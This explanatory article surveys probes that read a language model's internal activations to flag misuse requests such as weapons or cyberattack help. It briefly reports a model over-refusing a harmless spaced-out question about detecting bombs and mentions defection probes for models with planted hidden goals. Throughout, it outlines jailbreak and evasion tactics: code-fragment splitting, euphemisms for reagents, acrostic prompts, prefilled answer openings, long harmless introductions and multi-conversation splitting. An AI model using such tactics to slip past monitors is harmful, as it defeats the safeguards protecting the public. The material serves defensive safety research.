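# Screening for AI misuse from a model's internal states before harmful text is generated

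## What does it mean to screen a model's internal states for misuse?

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, turns a user's request into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the result to pick the next piece of text. Researchers call these numbers activations, or internal states. Screening them for misuse means running a small classifier, called a probe, on them while the model works, and interrupting the exchange when the probe's score indicates that the user wants help with something like a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both run such probes on conversations with real users.

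Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse mitigations as techniques that prevent malicious users from carrying out cyberattacks, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the like. A model's own misbehaviour is a separate problem. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes misuse from malfunction. Probes can be used for both problems. In 2024 Anthropic described "defection probes", which predict from activations when a model with a deliberately planted hidden goal is about to act on it. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who writes the prompt and can keep rewording it until something works.

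### From a request to the first word of the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when someone asks it how to make a bomb. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Each token gets its own list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, so that the numbers at "bomb" come to reflect the earlier word "make". The layer's other component, a multi-layer perceptron, reworks the numbers at each position separately.

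One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in 2026, has 93 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Counting just one list per layer, there are about 670,000 numbers for a single token and more than 13 million for a question of twenty tokens. Normally the system discards these numbers after using them once.

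To make sense of such numbers, Lindsey and colleagues broke them down into "features", patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. In the bomb question, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and other features that respond to dialogue between a user and an assistant activated a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. Before the model had produced any text, that cluster raised the probability of the token "I", which very often begins Claude's refusals.

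A request can be harmful even when no single word in it is. The same researchers asked Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses this request because mixing the two gives off a toxic gas. A list of banned words would let the request through. To refuse it, the model has to combine information about the two products in its layers.

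These traces need some caution because they come from a simplified stand-in for the model, and the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers checked the stand-in by suppressing features in the real model and watching the output change. The traces are good evidence that a harmful request can leave a readable mark on the activations before any output exists, but they do not show how often this happens.

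### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can place a safeguard at several points along this path. One is the trained refusal in the bomb example. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm from its initial training on internet text, and that later safety training connects these to general features for harmful requests, which then trigger a refusal. A trained refusal can draw on everything the model computes. Its weakness is that the same computation interprets the request and writes the answer, so there is no independent check.

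Trained refusal can also give way to an attacker or block a harmless user. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an example of the second problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about how to detect a bomb, but refused the same question when the researchers put spaces between the letters of "bomb". It declined to give advice about "creating explosives", which nobody had asked for.

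A text classifier on the input is a separate model that reads the user's words and can block them before the guarded model writes anything, so it has no access to the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who exploited this by splitting a forbidden question into harmless fragments, each returned by a different function in a computer program. The attackers then told the model to combine the fragments and respond.

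A text classifier on the output checks the response instead. It can catch a harmful answer however the user obtained it, as long as the answer looks harmful on its own. Some attackers in the same study got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made dangerous instructions look like cooking instructions. An exchange classifier, which judges the response in the context of the input, removes much of this weakness.

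The probe reads the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output, rather than the text. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so activations in the middle of an answer can still reflect the question, and a probe applied there has some access to both. The probe also depends on how the guarded model processes the text. If the model never connects the clues in a disguised request, its activations may contain no sign of misuse for the probe to detect.

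Developers rarely rely on only one of these positions. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a general move towards "defence-in-depth", where safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring limit the damage when any one of them fails.

### Two meanings of "before"

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows why the timing of a probe's classification matters more than the probe's position. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the thing they spelled. The model wrote "BOMB", but its activations showed no sign that it had assembled the word beforehand; separate operations had each contributed letters to the output. At the end of the prompt, two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals were only about 2% as active as when the model was asked directly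 how to make a bomb. Features for making a bomb became strongly active only after the model had written "To make a bomb". It gave a little information, finished the sentence, and then refused.

A probe would probably have picked up very little signal from this prompt alone, but if it had kept running as the model generated the answer, the signal would have been much stronger within a few words.

Screening "before harmful text is generated" therefore covers two cases:

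- In prompt-time screening, the system reaches a verdict after the model has read the input and before it writes anything. Kramár and colleagues study probes of this kind.
- In generation-time screening, the system updates its verdict while the model writes and can halt the answer before the harmful part. The user may already have received a harmless opening. The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built works this way.

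*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a narrow form of generation-time screening, in which a probe scores the activations for the first few tokens of the response. If the score passes 0.5, the system stops the model and substitutes a refusal.

### Thresholds and errors

Whether it reads text or activations, a classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse, so reducing both error rates requires a better classifier.

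Because harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and that a classifier catches all of them, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will also flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so about ten out of every eleven flags will be wrong.

Companies often report a third figure, the refusal rate, which is the share of all production traffic that a safeguard blocks, rightly or wrongly. They can measure it without deciding which real conversations were harmful. When nearly all traffic is harmless and the safeguard blocks little of it, the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate.

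### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" request is a mild one, since the model complied for only one sentence. Other jailbreaks use role-play, ciphers, translation, or long conversations that gradually approach the forbidden subject.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting approaches that reliably bypass safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon, for example, would need correct and detailed help with most of the many steps, and would lack the expertise to notice a wrong answer. A jailbreak that works on one question in five would be of limited use to such a person,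 but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

In the most successful case in their tests, an attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a process has ten steps, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and a partial answer may be enough for some of them. Sharma and colleagues present a somewhat fuller model of this kind as an illustration, not an estimate. Because the odds of success fall with each added step, developers often test whether one strategy can get past a safeguard on a whole set of questions, and worry less about single leaks.

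### Why developers looked inside the model

The immediate predecessor of today's probes was a system that classified text. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of language models, one screening Claude's input and the other its output. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and which is forbidden, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had another model use these rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, then trained the classifiers on them. The output classifier scored the answer at every token, so the system could send text to the user as the model produced it and stop when the score passed a threshold.

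The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, no submitted attack got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to offer to customers.

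A second version, for chemical weapons, had smaller classifiers, recalibrated thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. It refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. On 5,000 sampled conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

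Text classifiers evidently could work, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the extra computation and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could deploy them. Cost is the plainest reason for using activations. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost, whereas the first model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added expense.

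The original work on probes also suggests that a small classifier could be good enough. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained simple classifiers on each layer of image-recognition networks to see how the layers represented a picture. They compared these probes to thermometers because the probes took readings without changing the network. Probes on deeper layers generally did better. Those layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, but the network had rearranged the information into a form that a simple classifier could use. The same logic applies to a harmful request. A text classifier has to work out the meaning of the words from scratch, which takes a fairly large model, whereas a probe can use the processing that the guarded model has already done.

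*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports on probes with 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the size of the open model they read. On three public collections of harmful and harmless text, the probes reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. These results come from one model and benchmark data, and the spread in scores suggests that the probes' accuracy depends heavily on the test.

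In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used probes as a safeguard, training them to detect requests about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). The better probes performed as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and required almost no extra computation. Nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, and the researchers warned that they might withstand such attacks less well than a separate classifier, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

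## How does a probe turn activations into a verdict?

To build a probe, developers start with exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. They run these through the model they want to guard, store the activations, and fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from those activations. Then they choose a threshold using a separate set of exchanges.

### Collecting examples and storing activations

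The labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues label an exchange 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 if it does not, although their probe scores every token. Most tokens in a harmful exchange are innocent by themselves, so fitting the probe involves finding which ones justify the label. For a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers used a text classifier's score for each exchange, between 0 and 1, as the label. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. The researchers used only about a quarter of their training data, because more examples did not improve the probe.

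The harmless training examples need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions. The training data therefore included cyberattack requests, ordinary prompts unrelated to cybersecurity, and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Without hard negatives, a classifier could score well in training by flagging anything about hacking.

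Next, the developers run each exchange through the guarded model and save its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Kramár and colleagues saved one list of activations per token from a single layer near the middle of the model, so an exchange of 500 tokens produced 500 lists. They went over these lists 1,000 times while fitting the probe. Activations are specific to one model, so a developer who replaces the model has to collect them again and fit a new probe, but can reuse the labelled text.

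### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and p is the probe's score.

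Suppose a model represents a token with just three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe's weights are (0.8, −0.3, 1.2) with a constant of −1.0. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.5. Adding the constant gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. The system would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Fitting the probe means finding good values for the weights and the constant. For each training example, the software computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) when the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless, where p is the probe's score. A score of 0.82 gives a penalty of 0.20 if the example is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The software repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss.

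A real probe works the same way with longer lists. On Kimi K3, a linear probe would need 7,168 weights to read one layer and 666,624 to read all 93.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers use a probe's score mainly to rank exchanges, and they set the cut-off with data other than the training set, because harmful examples are common in the training set and very rare in real traffic. For the same reason, a score of 0.82 does not mean that an exchange has an 82% chance of being harmful.

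Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of the false positive and false negative rates on a validation set, a group of prompts used for neither training nor final testing. They gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary harmless prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues started with a limit on refusals, and set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be the score that only 100 exceed.

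### Scoring each token

A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, whatever the other activations are, which can be a limitation. For example, one activation might be high when an exchange involves code for breaking into a system, and another when the user is repairing their own software. Evidence of repair work should lower the score when it could explain the attack code, but should make no difference in a conversation about cooking. A linear probe subtracts the same amount in both cases.

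A small neural network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe, can handle the combination. It computes several weighted sums, replaces any negative results with zero, and computes a new weighted sum from what remains. The replacement step makes the effect of one activation depend on the others. An MLP probe requires fitting more weights, and its results depend more on chance, as described below.

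### Combining the token scores

Whichever method produces the token scores, the system still needs one score for the exchange. Researchers call this step pooling or aggregation, and it can change the verdict completely. Suppose that a probe reads ten tokens. Before the sigmoid, nine of them score −2, which is clearly harmless, and the seventh scores +6, which is clearly harmful. Four common rules give these results:

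| Rule | Combined score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | above 0.99 |
| Attention weighting | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 2.0 | 0.88 |

If only the seventh of ten tokens is harmful, averaging the probe's scores hides it because the other nine scores are low. Taking the maximum score detects it, but the maximum would be just as high if the probe had misjudged a harmless token. In a long exchange, the probe has thousands of chances to make that mistake.

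Attention weighting is a compromise that the probe learns from data. The probe has two lists of weights, one that produces a token's score, s, and one that produces its relevance, r. The combined score is the average of the token scores, weighted by e^r. In the table, the harmful token has a relevance of 4 and the others have 0, so it receives about 86% of the total weight. An attention probe can have several such pairs of lists, called heads, and add up their results. Kramár and colleagues combine attention weighting with a small neural network that processes the activations first.

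The moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used in their 2025 probes, rises higher when several tokens in a row score high. After each token, the new average lies halfway between the old average and the token's score, and the system keeps the highest value reached. One harmful token, scoring +6, brings the average to 2.0. If the eighth and ninth tokens also scored +6, it would rise to 4.0 and then 5.0. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues smooth scores similarly, averaging over 16 tokens in training, so that their probe can run while the model writes. For very long inputs, Kramár and colleagues designed variants that take maximums over single tokens or short windows.

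Another option is to pool the activations before scoring them. With a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores. Taking the maximum of each activation across tokens is not equivalent to taking the maximum score, because it can combine the first number from one token with the second number from another. The resulting list may resemble nothing the model ever computed. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that pooling by maximum made probes worse on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Probes did better when they read only the last token, to which the model's attention has already carried information from the rest of the text.

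### Layers and random starts

Developers also have to decide which layers of the model the probe should read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long list. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about CBRN weapons. None of these attackers' work was in the training data. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged the exchange. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded whenever it used fewer. The test used a fixed set of old attacks, so the figure does not measure how well the probe would hold up against people who adapt to it.

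A probe that reads a single layer seems to work well when that layer is somewhat past the middle of the model. Tillman and Mossing compared several evenly spaced layers and got roughly the best results about 75% of the way through. This fits the idea that early layers have not yet combined the words into a meaning. Probes that read all layers do better, which suggests that different layers also hold different information, and that a probe can find what is useful without the developer having to guess which layer to read.

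The result also depends partly on chance, because fitting usually begins from random weights, which the software generates from a number called a seed. For a simple linear probe the loss has one lowest point, so the starting weights matter little. Neural-network probes can end up with different weights, and Kramár and colleagues found large differences between probes that differed only in their seed. They trained many copies and kept the one that did best on validation data, which tended to do better on the test data as well. Choosing a good seed helps, but they concluded that good performance across different kinds of traffic requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

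AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and refine programs, did part of the probe design work. Starting from an attention probe, it found a design that beat the baseline probes in more than 95% of statistical resamplings of the results.

### Asking the model a question first

A plain probe has to use whatever the model happened to compute while processing the exchange. Tillman and Mossing tried to make the useful information easier to find with prompted probing, which adds a short instruction to the text, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the passage contains violence. The system then runs the model over the instruction and reads the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. They suspect that the question causes the model to gather relevant information from earlier tokens into this position.

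The tests covered harassment and violence, using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, as well as false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes were generally the best option when there were few labelled examples, but other probes caught up when there were many. Reading the model's own preference for "yes" or "no" was a strong baseline that required no training, but probes could beat it given enough data. Adding the model's answer to the probe's score brought almost no further benefit.

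Placing the instruction only at the end of the text works nearly as well as placing it at both the beginning and the end. A developer screening for several kinds of harm can therefore have the model process the exchange once, then process only a short question for each kind.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the instruction produces its effect. They added different texts after the user's request and read the activations at the end of each. One text was an unrelated fact about the ocean, and another told the model to read the message carefully. Others told it to start its response by naming the input's class. The classes were "malicious" and "benign" in one version, and an unexplained "A" and "B" in another.

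The researchers used three open models and 13 public datasets, and always tested the probe on a dataset that was absent from its training. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The table gives the average change in percentage points compared with no added text:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
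|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Telling Llama and Gemma to classify the input improved their probes' rankings, and meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones. Qwen's probe already had little room to improve. The gains were largest on the datasets where the probe was weakest without the instruction. On Llama, for example, the instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the AUC on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 81% to 91%.

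At a strict threshold, naming the real classes in the instruction worked better than using arbitrary labels. When David and Fomin allowed only 1% of harmless requests to be flagged, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by about 20 percentage points, while the A-or-B instruction lowered it by 8. On Gemma, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it by 24 points and the A-or-B instruction by 18. These figures are noisy, but a real screen has to keep false positives low, so a developer has good reason to name the actual classes.

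The results are less clear for probes that pool over all tokens. Some added text helped in 92% of the combinations that David and Fomin tried, but it did not always have to be an instruction to classify. With a maximum-based probe on Gemma, the AUC rose from 90.8% to 95.4% with the malicious-or-benign instruction and to 95.3% with the fact about the ocean. On Llama, the ocean fact did slightly better than the instruction. The conclusion that the improvement comes from asking the model to classify therefore depends mainly on probes that read a single position.

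### Detectors built from features and neurons

The weights of all these probes are hard to interpret. If a probe flags a harmless exchange, the developer cannot learn much about why from its 7,168 weights. Some researchers have therefore built detectors from parts that people can name.

One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, of which around 64 were active at a typical token. For each passage, they recorded the highest value each feature reached. They kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. Taking the maximum before scoring makes sense here because a high value means that a particular concept appeared somewhere in the passage.

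Probes that use autoencoder features generally beat plain last-token probes and could match prompted probes when labelled data was plentiful. For harassment, as few as ten features gave competitive results. But in two of four tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, the feature-based probes generalised worse than plain ones. The autoencoder also had to be trained on 136 billion tokens.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in a 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their feature-based classifiers for biological weapons could compete with probes on raw activations and had advantages in a few situations, but using features made the system considerably more complex. The researchers considered raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy is the main concern.

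Reading individual neurons would avoid the need for an autoencoder, since neurons are already part of the model. Each neuron in a multi-layer perceptron adds a fixed pattern to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons one by one because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

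In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models. They chose the neurons from descriptions of what activates them and what they contribute, without any labelled examples. These detectors generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Neurons may therefore be most useful for detecting new kinds of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

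### Rules over activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) combines trained detectors with human-written rules. The paper argues that a probe trained on a broad category tends to learn its topic, so a probe trained on hate speech, for example, may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. GAVEL instead detects 23 smaller "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content or discussing payment tools, and combines them with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule applies when the model is creating content and also telling someone to click on something, telling them to hand something over, or dealing with personal information.

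To train the detector, the researchers had a model revise about 300 short texts for each element while thinking about that element, and recorded the model's activations. They then trained a small neural network to estimate a separate probability for each element. The system keeps a list of the elements detected so far in the conversation and checks the rules against it. Changing a rule requires no retraining if the detector already covers its elements.

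Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier trained directly on activations from each category of misuse. Both monitored the open model Mistral-7B across nine categories, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GAVEL had an average AUC of 0.99, against 0.97 for the trained classifier. On harmless conversations close to the forbidden subjects, GAVEL's average false positive rate rounded to zero, while the trained classifier's was 7%. For phishing alone, the trained classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none.

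This comparison probably makes GAVEL look better than it is. The researchers wrote the rules for these nine categories, and one language model, GPT-4.1, generated both the training texts and the test conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations in UltraChat, a collection of general chat, and 0.8% in a set of everyday dialogues. Both rates are well above the 0.1% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed their classifiers on WildChat.

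The rules make some of these errors easier to anticipate. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda applies whenever the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics, which seems to include a student's essay about voting. A developer can notice this by reading the rule, and narrow the rule before the system blocks anyone.

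## At what moment can the system stop an answer?

A probe can score every token of an exchange, so a developer has to decide which scores can be used to stop the answer. The system can stop it after the model has read the input, during the first few tokens of the response, or at any point until the response ends. A later decision uses more information, but by then the user may have read more of the answer.

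| Moment | What the probe can use | What the user has seen | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the input | The whole input | Nothing | Requests whose meaning emerges only as the model answers |
| First few response tokens | The input and the opening of the answer | A few words, or nothing if the system holds them back | Answers that open harmlessly and turn harmful later |
| Throughout generation | The input and the answer so far | Everything sent before the halt | Harm that fits into a few words, or builds up over several conversations |

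### After the model has read the input

Prompt-time screening works on complete text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) contrasts this with screening streamed output, where a safeguard has to judge an unfinished answer. Developers can train the probe on labeled whole prompts and then use it on the same kind of text. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini had this advantage because it screened only inputs. Blocking a flagged prompt also saves the computation of writing an answer.

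However, the request may reveal little about what the answer will contain. The "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" prompt left almost no trace of a harmful request in the activations until the model had begun to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues similarly noticed that when attackers scattered a forbidden question across a computer program, the attack often became detectable once the model started responding. This was because the model had to reassemble the fragments in its output, and the result tended to resemble the ciphers that the classifiers had learned to block.

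Prompt-time screening can also be too strict. A question about a dangerous virus might lead to a detailed protocol or to public health advice, and a system that screens only the question treats both cases the same way.

### In the first few tokens of the response

Prefilling attacks give developers a reason to wait slightly longer before deciding whether to stop an answer. Some interfaces let the person sending a request also write the beginning of the model's answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies a cooperative opening, such as "Certainly, kicking off below", which the model then continues. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* argues that the activations at the end of such a prompt can resemble those of an ordinary helpful exchange, even though the harmful request appears earlier in the text.

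The paper's proposed remedy is response-time probing. The model writes five tokens, the system averages their activations, and a linear probe scores the average. If the score is too high, the system halts the answer and substitutes a refusal. Five tokens are only a few words, so a service could hold them back until they are scored without the user noticing much delay.

There is no sound evidence for how well this works. In November 2026 the paper's author, Subhadip Mitra, added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left its empirical results unsupported. The original version, from June, tested seven open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. It reported that the probe halted 78% to 82% of 40 prefilling attacks on each model, reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless prompts. On two models, a single token seemed to be enough.

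The June version also reported a failure that Mitra could not explain. When the attacks used unfamiliar openings, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B caught only 25% of the harmful answers. Probes on two Gemma models, reading the same layer or a deeper one, caught 75% and 100%. The notice covers all the empirical results, so it is now unclear whether the failure was real.

The paper's theoretical argument does not depend on these tests. It concerns safeguards that intervene only when the activations at one layer look different from those of harmless exchanges. An attacker who can keep the activations within the harmless range will get past any such safeguard, even if it checks at every token instead of once at the end of the prompt. The argument does not establish how hard such attacks are to find.

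An attacker can also evade a probe that checks only the opening of an answer by asking the model to begin with a harmless introduction longer than the part being checked. The probe will then have stopped running before the harmful part begins.

### While the model writes

Generation-time screening closes that gap by updating the score until the answer ends. *PGuard* (2026), a probe from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores the text up to each token in the same forward pass that processes that token and predicts the next one. The score for a token therefore arrives one pass after the model chose it. If a service sends each token immediately, the user will see the token that triggers the halt. Holding every token for one pass lets the service withhold it.

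How much the user sees before the system stops an answer depends on how soon the evidence becomes clear. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate monitor to follow a model's output as it appears. After seeing the first 18% of the response on average, the monitor reached an F1 score above 95%, comparable to checking the complete answer. In an answer of 500 tokens, that would be the first 90.

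A system might be able to judge an answer earlier from the model's activations than from its words. *AERIC* (2026) builds on the observation that activations can contain information about how a text will continue that can't be fully recovered from the words so far. A probe could use this information to act before the harm becomes explicit.

A probe's success rate may not show how much harmful text an attack produced before the probe flagged it. In one test, about 1.4% of jailbreak attempts got past the best probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, but the test counted a flag at any point as a successful defence. That included a flag at the last token, when a real user would already have read nearly all of the answer.

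The probe misses some harm even when it runs from beginning to end. An attacker can divide a project into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, so that no single exchange contains enough evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one response, which is to give the monitoring systems more context for users the company considers high risk.

Developers can check for misuse at more than one of these moments. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' exchange classifiers assess the prompt, then keep evaluating as the model responds. *PGuard* does the same with activations and uses different thresholds for the input and the response, so the developer can require stronger evidence at one stage than the other.

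### The prefix problem

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score a prefix, meaning the exchange so far.

A model can give two different answers to the same question about chlorine, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Both answers might begin with "Chlorine is a yellow-green gas that people use to disinfect water." The first might then explain how waterworks measure the dose, which gives it the label 0, while the second explains how to release the gas in a building, which gives it the label 1.

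Up to the end of the shared sentence, the model has processed exactly the same text, so its activations are the same in both cases. The probe must therefore give both openings the same score, p. Ordinary training applies the exchange's label at every token, which produces this combined penalty for each token of the opening:

−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The first term comes from the harmful answer and the second from the harmless one. The penalty is 2.41 at p = 0.1, which would be a reasonable score for a harmless sentence about disinfecting water, and reaches its minimum of 1.39 at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score for this harmless opening towards 50%. If nine in ten answers that begin this way turned harmful, training would push the score towards 90%.

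A score of 50% is correct if the developer wants it to forecast how the answer will end. *Predict, Don't React* deliberately treats screening as forecasting, which lets the system intervene early without anyone having to mark where the harm begins. But a system that acts on forecasts will sometimes stop an answer that would have stayed harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead want the probe to give a harmless opening a low score and raise the score only when harmful content appears.

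The most direct solution would be to label every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues did this for 29,000 prompts and responses. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that such labelling is extremely expensive, and also subjective because whether a token is harmful often depends on text far away from it. It instead monitors the internal features of an existing classifier, designed for complete texts, as the answer arrives, which requires no token labels. PGuard compromises by labelling segments of the text and applying the training penalty only at selected positions near the end of each segment, where the probe has most of the relevant context.

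Another option is to apply the label only to the last token, when the whole answer is available. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this. The probe learns to be right only at the end, which encourages it to trigger late. Training also doesn't constrain the scores in the middle, where a single mistaken flag would halt a harmless answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues instead train their probe to treat the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and to match the exchange's label over the last ten. For the tokens in between, extra penalties discourage scores that change often or fall after rising. They tested the probe on responses from the models it was guarding, and counted a response as flagged if any token's score crossed the threshold. Its average F1 score was 15.61% higher than the best earlier method's. Treating the first ten tokens as harmless suits most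 answers, but it seems risky for prefilling attacks, where the harmful part can begin almost immediately.

### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues keep the simple labels for whole exchanges and change how training uses them. Their first modification averages the probe's raw scores, before the sigmoid, over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

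Here zₜ is the raw score at token t and z̄ₜ is the average. If one token in a 16-token window scores +8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the window still looks harmless. If eight tokens score +8 and eight score −2, the average is 3. A single alarming word therefore affects the average much less than a passage that stays alarming. Of the several window sizes tested, around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

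The second modification concerns the prefix problem directly. Instead of counting the penalty at every position equally, training gives more weight to positions where the probe's averaged score is high:

L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

In this formula, y is the exchange's label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unevenly training distributes the weight. A very small τ puts almost all of it on the highest-scoring position, and a very large τ weights all positions equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

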